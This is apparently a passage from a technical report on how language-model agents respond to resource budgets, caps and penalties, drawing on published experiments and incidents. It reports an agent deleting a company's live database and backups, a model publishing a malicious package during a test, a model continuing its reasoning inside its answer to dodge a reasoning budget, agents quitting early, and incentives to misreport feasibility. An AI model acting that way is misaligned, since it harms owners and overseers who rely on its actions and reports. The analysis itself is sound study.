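A model that finishes within its budget after training with a penalty has not necessarily learned to value saving resources. The penalty is part of the formula that training maximises. It becomes a resource penalty in the sense used so far only if the model has an objective of its own that includes it. When the trained model is in use, it usually receives no reward, so there is no deduction for it to avoid.

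In the running example, suppose training rewards 12*c* − *c*² − 4*c*, the prompt always states a budget of 4 units, and three models all learn to use 4. The first weighs the benefit of each unit against the penalty of 4 per unit. The second habitually uses about 4 units on this kind of task. The third uses whatever amount the prompt allows. All three earn a reward of 16, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores.

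The three models behave differently on a task that matters ten times as much. The first uses 5.8 units if it correctly identifies the higher stakes, while the second still uses 4. The third uses 4 if the prompt says 4, and 100 if someone types 100 by mistake. A designer who expects one of these models but has trained another will protect against the wrong failure.

Lamb and colleagues' results are evidence against a fixed habit, at least for steps and tokens, because the models used more when the stated budget was larger, including at budget sizes they had not seen in training. The results don't separate the other two possibilities. None of the experiments made a task more valuable while keeping its budget the same. The prompts also told the models to stay strictly within the budget, so a tendency to follow instructions would explain the compliance just as well as a concern for resources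 would.

A model that had learned to save resources in general should also save the ones nobody counts. The step budgets didn't count calls, or reasoning up to 768 tokens for the larger model, so a model that had learned only to keep its step count low would use both freely. The published results don show which of these the models learned. But the model that closed its reasoning section and kept reasoning in its answer had clearly not learned to value shorter reasoning.

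Training with a cutoff reveals even less about what the model values. Every run under Trunc stays within budget because the environment stops it, so Lamb and colleagues warn that this compliance is no evidence that the model has learned to stop by itself. Overspending once the cutoff is gone doesn't show that the model wants more resources, since it may never have learned what to do after reaching the budget. The argument that a binding cap gives an agent reason to seek slack applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model actually pursues the benefit the cap restricts.

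A designer could test for thrift more directly by leaving the budget out of the prompt and seeing whether the model still economises. Other tests include raising the stated value of the task, reporting a false count of the steps used, or offering an uncounted resource that does the same work as a counted one. A model that saves steps only when the prompt mentions a limit has learned to respond to a budget. If it also avoids waste without one, thrift becomes a more plausible explanation, although the behaviour could still be a habit left over from training.

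## How language-model agents behave as a budget runs down

An agent that managed its budget well would weigh the resources each step would use against what the step was likely to add, and stop when the next step wasn't worth taking. Current language-model agents often fail at this. Some ignore the limit, some rush as it approaches, some stop with most of the budget unused, and some keep working on a task they can't finish.

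Each of these patterns could be a response to the limit or a mistake about what the task needs. Suppose the agent in the running example has a cap of 4 units and stops after 3, although the fourth would add 5. It may be holding back because the cap is close, or it may wrongly expect another unit to add nothing. A designer can find out which by telling it the cap is 6. The agent will use more if it was holding back, but will still stop at 3 if it misjudged the fourth unit.

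An agent's behavior also depends on what it knows about the limit. A designer can enforce a limit without mentioning it, state it once at the start, or show the remaining amount throughout the job. An agent that doesn't know about a limit can't respond to it, however close the cutoff is.

### Ignoring the limit

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent service, describes an agent with a spending cap that its instructions didn't mention. The agent was told to write a report on a software market and to keep researching until it was confident that the report was complete. Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at ten cents. The agent made ten web searches and hadn't started writing when the service paused it. By then it had spent 12 cents, because the service checks the total only between requests to the model. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent finished the report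 for a total of $1.83. If it had known about the ten-cent cap, it could have tried to write a shorter report.

Other agents seem to ignore their budgets because nothing regularly shows them how much they have left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent could search the web or open a page, with a separate budget for each. A run ended when the agent gave its answer or used up either budget.

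| Agent | Budget for each tool | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| Standard | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| Standard | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| With budget tracker | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

The standard agent made barely more searches with a budget of 100 than with a budget of 30. It averaged fewer with a budget of 10, but the cutoff shortens every run that would have needed more than 10 searches, so an agent that ignored its budget could have the same average.

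With a budget of 100, the agent stopped when it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck. The paper describes it as unaware of its unused resources. Only about one in eight of its answers was correct, so it seems to have misjudged its own progress. There is no sign that it was responding to the limit.

The researchers then added a budget tracker. Before the first step, it gives the agent a short guide to using its tools at different levels of remaining budget. After each tool response, it lists the calls used and remaining for each tool, with an instruction to make the best use of the remaining calls. With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker used more of its budget than the standard agent. It opened nearly twice as many pages, and accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

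The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which the agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 matches the standard agent with a budget of 100 while making 40% fewer searches. That result is useful for cutting costs, but the comparison varies both the budget and the tracker. At the same budget, the tracker led the agent to do more.

With a budget of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, though improvement in all nine is unlikely to be luck. The tests can't show whether the agents responded to the numbers or to the advice that came with them. Numbers alone may have little effect, judging by Ramp Labs' coding agents and the models that Lamb and colleagues trained only for success.

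Training an agent to weigh cost doesn't guarantee that it will respond well to a hard cap. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a system that chooses at each step between a cheap model and an expensive one. After training with one fixed trade-off between success and cost, the system didn't fully adapt to different hard caps.

### Rushing near the end of the context window

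A model's context window is the text it can refer to at one time, including its own output. The window's size in tokens limits how long an agent can work before it has to summarise or discard earlier material. Some models change their behaviour as they approach this limit, and occasionally long before.

When the software company Cognition moved its coding agent, Devin, to a new model, it found that the model's behaviour changed as its context window filled. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model ran many tool calls in parallel early on and became more cautious later. Near the end of the window, it summarised its progress and was quicker to settle on a fix. It also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room and no need to save tokens. In some cases it used more tokens on notes and summaries than on the problem itself.

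Cognition first told the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early. That wasn't enough, so the company repeated the instruction at the end. It got better results by switching to a version of the model with a one-million-token context window while still capping use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model worked normally.

This fix is close to a test of telling an agent that its cap is higher than it really is. The enforced limit stayed at 200,000 tokens and only the limit the model perceived changed, so the shortcuts must have been largely a response to the perceived limit. The model's poor estimates made the problem worse. Cognition found that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and stated these wrong estimates very precisely.

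According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 receive the size of their context window at the start of a conversation and an update on the remaining tokens after each tool call, so the model should not have had to guess. The documentation says Anthropic trained the models to use this information to keep working until the very end. Neither company explains why a model that receives these updates would still underestimate how many tokens it had left.

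Anthropic had the same problem in its own coding work. Its post on software for long-running agents reports that summarising the earlier conversation didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, so the company had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. On its own, this is weaker evidence than Cognition's fix that the model was responding to the limit. Cognition's fix let the conversation grow as long as before, but a fresh start also empties the window, and models become less accurate as their windows fill. Starting fresh might therefore help even if the model wasn't responding to the remaining space.

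The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early without any special treatment, and Anthropic removed the fresh starts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how the software around a model can depend on assumptions that later models make obsolete. These are developers' accounts of their own products, without published counts of how often the behaviour occurred, but two companies described it independently.

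Cognition's fix has a drawback for designers who rely on hard caps. An agent that estimates it has 800,000 tokens to spare has no reason to prepare for a cutoff at 200,000, so other software has to save its work. Cognition already had systems for this, and kept them because the model's notes left out important details.

### Stopping with most of the budget left

Agents can also finish early when no limit is close. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had $3,000 for calls to the model, paid access to graphics chips, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could check their remaining money, computing and time at any time, and according to the logs they often did. Their instructions encouraged them to use what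 was left.

One agent used just over a third of its $3,000 budget, and the other used about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had again recommended rejecting the paper. The people who wrote the original papers also rejected both agents' work.

Leaving money unspent isn't necessarily a mistake, because more work doesn't always improve the result. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have improved the papers much, since the agents had settled on weak approaches and kept qualifying their claims instead of starting again. But they chose these approaches very early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five, with almost all of its budget left to try something else.

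This looks like poor estimation rather than a response to the limit. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learn from human writing how much work fits into a few hours, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in that period. The experiment didn't vary the budget, so it can't rule out that the agents were saving money. The agents also lost track of other instructions. Early in the runs, they acknowledged rules about how long to explore, but they ignored them later. An agent may also forget a budget stated only once, long before the budget becomes relevant.

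In another run on one of the two questions, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. However, the set-up differed in that the surrounding software sent this agent a new review and restarted it whenever it stopped, unless it had used up one of its budgets. The agent therefore couldn't leave all its budgets unspent, so the run is poor evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more inclined to spend than Opus 4.8.

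A common remedy when an agent stops early is to prompt it to continue. In PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small language models, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to carry on each time it stopped before its time was up, according to the published results. The researchers who developed the budget tracker also tried automatic prompting. Whenever the search agent proposed an answer, it received a message saying that it had calls left and should look at other sources. This improved the standard agent's accuracy up to a point, and adding the tracker allowed it to improve further.

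In other cases, an agent stops early because it sees how much of its budget is left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature, available for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for a whole job. The countdown differs from both a resource penalty and a hard cap, because using tokens doesn't lower the model's score and reaching zero doesn't stop it. The model may go over the budget to finish an action if interrupting it would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic recommends adding an enforced limit on the length of each response.

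If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope sharply, or stop with a partial result. Anthropic gives the example of a 20,000-token budget for several hours of coding. Refusing can be the right choice. An agent with 4 units shouldn't start plan C, which needs 6, if the plan is worth nothing unfinished. But the user loses useful work if the model overestimates what the task needs.

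The countdown can also be wrong. The developer's software usually resends the whole conversation in each round of an agent's work, but the countdown includes each message only once. In one worked example, the software sends about 20,800 tokens over three rounds, while the model uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, including text it has written that the software never sends back. If a developer resends everything and also lowers the remaining budget by hand, the countdown falls too fast. The model then responds to the limit as intended but finishes sooner than it needs to.

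Anthropic advises developers to choose a budget by measuring how many tokens their tasks use without one, then starting at the 99th percentile. If the model used this purely as a limit, the budget would affect only about one task in a hundred, so it would mainly guard against runaway jobs.

### Continuing with work that will fail

An agent has to recognise that a task is hopeless to stop it in good time. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict this, and how much more of their budget they would use on tasks they would finish. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

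The agents worked on four kinds of task: solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, answering questions that need several searches, repairing real software, and managing a simulated warehouse. The budget limited tokens in the first two and turns in the third. The warehouse task had three budgets at once, for money, time and storage space.

The researchers first recorded complete runs with no budget. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn, with a summary of what it had used, and asked for a lower and an upper estimate of what it still needed. The model could instead declare the task impossible. Repeating this at every turn produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each model and task.

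The ranges often missed the true amount. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the warehouse task, where about half of its ranges contained the true amount. None of Qwen3-235B's did on the search questions. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Estimates did not always improve as a run went on. Gemini became much better at predicting whether it would solve a Sokoban puzzle, while Qwen became worse at predicting whether it would repair the software.

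A more capable model isn't necessarily a better estimator. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but they define budget awareness inconsistently. In the introduction it means the share of ranges that contain the true amount, and in a later section it means accuracy at predicting whether the task is feasible. The published results include success rates for only 15 of the 20 combinations, because the warehouse has no separate measure of success. For those 15, the two definitions give correlations of about 0.44 and 0.45. All three correlations are moderate at best, and 15 data points are too few to establish the size of the relationship with much confidence.

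The models also kept predicting success on runs that eventually failed. After using 60% of the budget, they still did so more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the models' predictions were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if they had stopped each run when the model first declared the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per estimate on successful runs |
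|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on software repairs, and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs were too short for an early warning.

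A late warning can save so much because the rule stops a run the first time the model declares the task impossible. If a model had an independent 25% chance of doing so at each turn, it would do so at least once within three turns in 58% of runs. False alarms are also more damaging on long tasks, because every turn is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded.

The agents had no budget to respond to while they worked, so these results are about estimation, not about how an agent responds to a limit. They also suggest that some of the waste came from models not acting on judgements they could make, because the models had continued with many runs that they later called impossible when asked. Regularly asking the agent whether the task is still feasible might therefore help.

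The savings might be smaller in a live system because the calculation doesn't subtract the tokens the model uses to produce an estimate at every turn. An agent might also answer differently if it knew that answering "impossible" would end its run. If its objective rewards finishing the task, it would have a reason to sound optimistic, just as an agent under a binding cap has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

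A designer can get some of the estimates without asking the agent. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a simple projection, which multiplies the average amount used per turn by the number of turns remaining. If an agent has spent $300 in three turns and has nine left, the projection is another $900. The models usually predicted storage use better than this, but for money the projection was often about as good. The projection works less well when the agent can't tell how many turns it has left, as is usual in coding or research.

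Training helps models recognise failure more than it helps them estimate resource use. On Sokoban, training a small model on worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training with rewards, its estimated ranges for resource use contained the true amount 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. On a different kind of task, trained models scored only 17% to 36% as high as on the original one.

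Whether to stop a run at the first warning depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose half of an agent's runs fail, each failure costs $1, and stopping at the first warning saves half of that cost but lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points. Stopping then saves 25 cents per run on average and loses 0.04 successes, so it is worthwhile if a success is worth less than $6.25. On a task worth $1,000, the owner would do better to let the agent continue and rely on a hard cap to end the runs that never finish.

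## What remains when a limit stops the work

When a hard cap ends a run, the owner's loss depends on the task. A market report with four of its six sections is still useful. A database migration stopped two-thirds of the way through may leave customers' records split between two systems.

A task has **graceful degradation** if a slightly smaller budget makes the result only slightly worse and never leaves a harmful half-finished state. The benefit in the running example declines this way, so it can represent the report task. Suppose the migration also needs 6 units, is worth 36 once complete, and causes 20 in damage if it stops partway.

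| Units before the cutoff | Value of the report | Value of the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | −20 |
| 4 | 32 | −20 |
| 5 | 35 | −20 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 |

Losing the sixth unit takes 1 off the value of the report and 56 off the value of the migration.

The order of the work also affects what remains. The agent in Avilla's tutorial did all its searches before starting to write its report, so it had no text when it reached the ten-cent cap. A designer can also make a migration safer to interrupt by splitting it into six tables and switching each one over completely before starting the next. A cap of 4 units then leaves four tables in the new system and two in the old, which is harmless if the programs that use them can read both systems.

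Ye and Tan borrow a related distinction from older computer science. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, while a contract algorithm is given its budget before it starts and is designed to use all of it, so it may have no usable answer if stopped early. Ye and Tan want agents to work like contract algorithms, which requires telling each agent its budget before it starts.

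### Who chooses the stopping point

An agent with a resource penalty chooses where to stop. Suppose finishing a migration is worth 36 and uses 6 units of resources, and the agent's objective also counts the damage from leaving the migration unfinished. With a penalty of 4 per unit, finishing scores 36 − 24 = 12, so the agent does the whole job. With a penalty of 7, finishing would score 36 − 42 = −6, so it never starts. No penalty makes it plan to stop partway, because every partway point scores less than doing nothing.

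An unannounced cap of 4 units removes that choice. The agent starts the migration, expecting 36, but the cutoff leaves it at −20. If the designer announces the cap, the agent can see that the migration needs more than 4 units and choose a smaller job.

The per-unit penalty works less well when the agent underestimates the job. Suppose the agent has used 6 units and finds that it needs 2 more. Finishing would gain 56, counting the damage avoided, and add 8 to the penalty, so the agent continues. If this happens ten times, it will have used 26 units and incurred a total penalty of 104 for a result worth 36. Each decision to continue was sensible given what the agent knew, but the penalty alone sets no maximum on total use when the job keeps growing.

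### How far use can exceed a cap

In practice, an agent can also exceed a hard cap. A cap that counts tokens after each call, like Ye and Tan's, can't stop the call that goes over the limit, only the next one.

Suppose an agent has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 95,000. If it starts one more call of up to 16,000 tokens, its use can reach 111,000. If it starts four such calls in parallel, each of them passes the check, because the count still shows 95,000. Total use can then reach

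95,000 + 4 × 16,000 = 159,000 tokens.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this problem with three helper agents that shared a cap of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each helper's call cost 23. When the program checked the total before each call and recorded the cost afterwards, in each of the 30 trials all three helpers passed the check and together spent 69. When the program first reserved an estimated 31 for each call, only one helper could start, and it spent 23. The trials were nearly identical because the model's settings removed most of the randomness, so they show how the overspending happens but not how often. Khan found the same pattern in 11 of 110 cases that he collected by searching public bug trackers for budget problems.

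Reserving the most that each call could use, as the *BOSS* ledger does, prevents the overshoot. Any unused part of the reservation goes back to the budget. At 95,000 tokens, a reservation of 16,000 doesn't fit, so none of the four calls starts and use stays at 95,000. A check without a reservation isn't enough, because it can reject a call that is too large but doesn't set any quota aside, as *Agent libOS* (2026) explains for its own agent software. If the outcome of a call is unclear and no better measurement exists, that software counts the full reservation as used.

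Reserving the maximum wastes capacity when calls usually use less. Suppose each call in the example uses only 4,000 tokens. All four calls can start together only while total use is at or below 36,000 tokens. Beyond that, fewer can run at once, and at 88,000 no reservation fits. The agent gets 22 calls, although 25 would have stayed within the cap.

Khan measured similar waste in a small live trial with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The software completed 22 tasks, refused the other 18, and spent 4.04 cents. Each reservation was about 5.6 times the actual cost, so the remaining 0.96 cents could not cover another one, although it would have paid for about five more tasks. Counting the tokens in each prompt exactly, instead of estimating them from its length, brought reservations close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

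The reservation also has to be a true maximum. Khan warns that providers of some reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the stated output limit doesn't cover. Use of those models can exceed the cap despite a reservation, so he recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

### Leaving room to finish

Designers can make a cutoff less disruptive without letting the agent negotiate it. The simplest way is to tell the agent how much of its budget remains. Anthropic's countdown is meant to let the model finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising its findings, although agents differ in how well they use such warnings. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests that an agent near its limit could simplify its approach or accept lower quality. It also points out that a cutoff can destroy what the agent has learned and planned, so the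 agent needs to save that as well as its work.

A second design stops new work at a lower threshold. Ye and Tan suggest watching whichever allowance is closest to running out. If an agent has used 30% of its time, 45% of its tokens and 82% of its searches, it has already passed a warning threshold of 80%. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of a program that coordinates coding agents, describes a similar rule. When 20% or less of the budget remains, the agent gets one final turn to save its work and write a summary.

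An agent that starts wrapping up at a fixed percentage of its cap may start too late. Suppose the agent with the 100,000-token cap needs 10,000 tokens to wrap up. If it makes one call at a time, each using up to 16,000 tokens, it has to start its last new call when it has used no more than 74,000. If it makes four calls at once, it has to start the last batch at or below 26,000. In either case, a threshold of 80,000 could leave too little to wrap up if the calls used their full allowance.

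Software outside the agent has to restrict what the agent can do with the tokens reserved for wrapping up. Otherwise, an agent whose objective rewards better results has a reason to use them on the task, and the work still stops abruptly, just later, when they run out.

If stopping safely means undoing the work, the reserve has to grow as the work progresses. Suppose each unit used on the work takes another quarter of a unit to undo. With a cap of 4, the agent has to start undoing the work after 3.2 units, because that takes the remaining 0.8. A job that needs 3.5 units would fit under the cap, but an agent that isn't sure the job will fit must either start undoing it at 3.2 or risk being unable to undo it fully.

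Some work can be set up to take effect completely or not at all. Database engineers call such work a transaction, and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. One method is to hold back changes to the outside world until the job has passed its checks, as *Cordon* (2026) proposes. Another is to let each step take effect and undo it if a later step fails, as in *SagaLLM* (2025).

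*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the bookings immediately, since it can cancel them, but holds the email until every booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email, though the customer may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee.

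In a test on 30 simulated retail service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each call, the software completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray changes behind. Most alternatives completed between 0 and 7%. One that restores a saved checkpoint completed 53%, which is too close to count as a difference, but restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. In a separate test, the software with the holding step sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

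The researchers interrupted the work with errors and timeouts, not exhausted budgets. A cap would interrupt it in a similar way, as long as it didn't also stop the software that cancels the bookings, so that software needs its own resource allowance.

### A recovery pool that nobody can refill

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine several of these designs to protect agents from attackers who try to run up their token use. A trusted program outside the agent divides each task into subtasks and gives each subtask a single token allowance, based on what similar work normally uses. Restarting a subtask doesn't renew its allowance. The program also reserves the maximum number of tokens each call could use, and sets aside 10% of the task's token budget for recovery.

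When a subtask uses up its allowance or gets stuck in a loop, the program stops ordinary work and checks what has happened, for instance in the company's order records. It keeps completed steps and doesn't let the agent repeat a step whose outcome the program can't establish. It then gives the agent a fresh conversation containing only verified information, and the agent continues on tokens from the pool. A task gets at most three such attempts. The pool is part of the original budget and can't be refilled, so an agent can't gain extra budget by starting work it can't finish.

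The tests used 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service, and two language models. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no token budgets. Without an attack, both agents solved 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the budgeted agent solved 86% and the comparison agent 83%. Their average token use differed by less than 2%.

The researchers then tried three attacks and, with Qwen, compared the system with and without its recovery mechanism:

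| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| One very large response from a tool | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| Repeated false timeouts | 55% | 31% | 32% |

Recovery raised success by 24 to 41 percentage points, and the agents used less than two fifths of the pool on average. The extra tokens may not be the main reason for the improvement, because a fresh conversation also removes the attacker's padding and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

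Even with recovery, the limits sometimes lowered the success rate. Under the heaviest padding, the Qwen agent used 22.5% fewer tokens than the comparison agent but solved 43% of tasks instead of 57%. The tradeoff was much better under the largest tool response, where token use fell by 77% and success by only 3 percentage points. Success means the whole task ended correctly, so these rates don't show how many failed tasks left an order or a booking half changed.

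### What lower token use says about quality

Ye and Tan ran four experiments to see how limits affect results. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested and reviewed it. The agents attempted each problem twice. In one attempt, they had a cap of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular messages about their budget. In the other, they had no token cap, up to six rounds, and no budget messages.

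| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%, and its variance was 525 times lower. But the token cap can't have stopped any of the limited runs. A single run stopped at 50,000 tokens would have produced a variance of about 31 million, three times the reported 10.1 million. The reduction must have come from the limit on rounds, the budget messages, or other differences between the setups, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

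The average also overstates the reduction in tokens on a typical problem. Without limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs accounted for much of the total. Preventing those runs is useful and lowers both the average and the variance, but lower token use is little evidence of the quality of the code.

The agents solved 42 of the 70 problems without limits and 37 with them. Ye and Tan report that this difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but that doesn't show that the limits were harmless. Working back from the *p*-value, the limits' effect on the share of problems solved could range roughly from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 2. An owner who needs a particular problem solved might not accept the worst of that range, but one who pays for tokens might, because each solved problem took about 6,500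 tokens with limits and 58,000 without.

Their research experiment measured variation in quality directly, using language models as judges. Across 50 topics, the variance of the scores was almost 27 times lower with limits. Most of that difference came from one run without limits that failed badly. When that run is excluded, the variance is 1.4 times lower with limits.

In a smaller test with 24 crisis announcements, one agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. A limit can prevent this failure, and the agent with limits did submit its draft. The limits reduced token use by 23%, with no clear difference in quality.

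The remaining experiment comes closest to testing graceful degradation. Agents solved 50 logic puzzles with three levels of effort and three time limits:

| Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Puzzles solved | Puzzles that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 70% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 718 | 76% | 14% |
| 90 seconds | 1,519 | 86% | 10% |

Success fell gradually as the limits tightened because more puzzles hit the cutoff, and each of those puzzles was left with no answer. If every timeout counted as a failure, the 16-point gap in success between the tightest and loosest settings equals the difference in timeouts, and agents that finished in time gave wrong answers on 4% of the puzzles under both settings.

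## Resource use as a stand-in for impact

A designer may limit an agent's resources to restrict what it can do with them, rather than to save money. The designer hopes that an agent with few resources can change only a little, and so controls resource use as a proxy for impact, which is harder to measure.

Resource use is an attractive proxy for impact because software already counts tokens, payments and electricity, while researchers have no agreed measure of an agent's impact on the world. Arbital argues that counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because every action affects everything to some degree. Even twitching a thumb will eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. Overman and Bayati list later proposals that penalise irreversible changes, or changes in what the agent could do afterwards. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures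 how much an agent can influence its surroundings, and *POLAR* (2026) scores calls to outside software by how far other calls could reverse them. These measures can rank the same actions differently. Moving a million files to another folder changes far more than deleting one file, but the move is easy to undo and the deletion may be permanent.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly examined the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. A deployed agent is therefore more likely to have a running count of its tokens than of its side effects.

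### Why large effects should need large inputs

Some of the disasters that first worried safety researchers would require enormous resources. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes control of the Earth's resources for mass production and starts colonising other planets. An agent that can't buy materials, rent machines or run for more than an hour would make little progress on that plan.

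Suppose no plan available to the agent produces more than *r* units of effect per unit of resource. Under a hard cap of *B*, the total effect is at most *r* × *B*. If *r* is 5 and the cap is 4 units, the effect can't exceed 20, whatever the agent's goals or abilities. A resource penalty gives a weaker guarantee, because the amount the agent uses depends on how much the task matters. With a penalty of 4 per unit, the agent in the running example uses 5.8 units when the task matters ten times as much, so its effect could reach 29.

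The designer doesn't have to list the harms to prevent, which is an advantage over rules against particular outcomes. But *r* has to cover every plan the agent might find, so it isn't enough that plans with large effects usually need more resources.

### Four combinations

| | Little effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Little use** | Renaming a file | Deleting a company's database with one command |
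| **Heavy use** | Searching for large prime numbers for a year | Taking over the Earth's resources to make paperclips |

A resource limit correctly allows the file and stops the paperclips. It also stops the search for primes, which does little to the world beyond using electricity and wearing out some computers. The owner can see that this work is harmless and easily correct the mistake by raising the cap.

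Lowering the cap doesn't rule out harmful actions that use few resources. An agent limited to 10 commands instead of 100 can still use one of them to delete the database. It can also do great damage with one message sent to the wrong person or one published file. The agent doesn't need the resources to destroy a million records or deliver a million copies, because other people's machines do that when they receive the instruction.

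### One deletion and one published package

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, relying largely on the founder's account, reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into mismatched login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, erased the database and its recent backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

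Jacobs gives no token count for the whole session, but the deletion itself took one call. The damage it did depended on Railway's service, which asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Railway has since broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Where the policy applies, the same call with the same number of tokens leaves the customer two days to notice the mistake. The effect per unit, *r*, therefore depends partly on other companies and can change without the agent's designer knowing.

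Publishing also multiplies the effect of a small input. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet by mistake and published a malicious software package in a public registry. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The number of systems depended on who installed the package during that hour, not on how many tokens the model used.

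The run as a whole was long, however. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it took 1,881 actions, and each run in this and three related incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The model spent most of its session trying to get the package uploaded, and succeeded at around action 1,400. These figures don't include tokens or money, but the complete run still counts as heavy use with a large effect, and only its last step was small. The deletion is better evidence that an agent can do great damage with few resources.

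### What happens when the agent optimises

Penalising resource use also makes the agent prefer plans that achieve the most per unit of resource, and those may be the plans with the largest side effects.

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct errors in its customer records. The agent can check and edit the affected records one by one, or rewrite the whole table with one command. The command misses a few errors and damages records that were correct, but the agent's objective doesn't count that damage.

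| Plan | Units used | Benefit | Side effects | Score at a price of 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one by one | 6 | 30 | 1 | 24 |
| Rewrite the table | 2 | 28 | 20 | 26 |

With no penalty or cap, the agent edits the records one by one, because that plan scores 30 and rewriting the table scores 28. Any penalty above 0.5 per unit makes it rewrite the table instead. A cap of 4 units has the same result, because editing the records one by one takes more than that. Either limit cuts resource use by two thirds but multiplies the side effects by 20.

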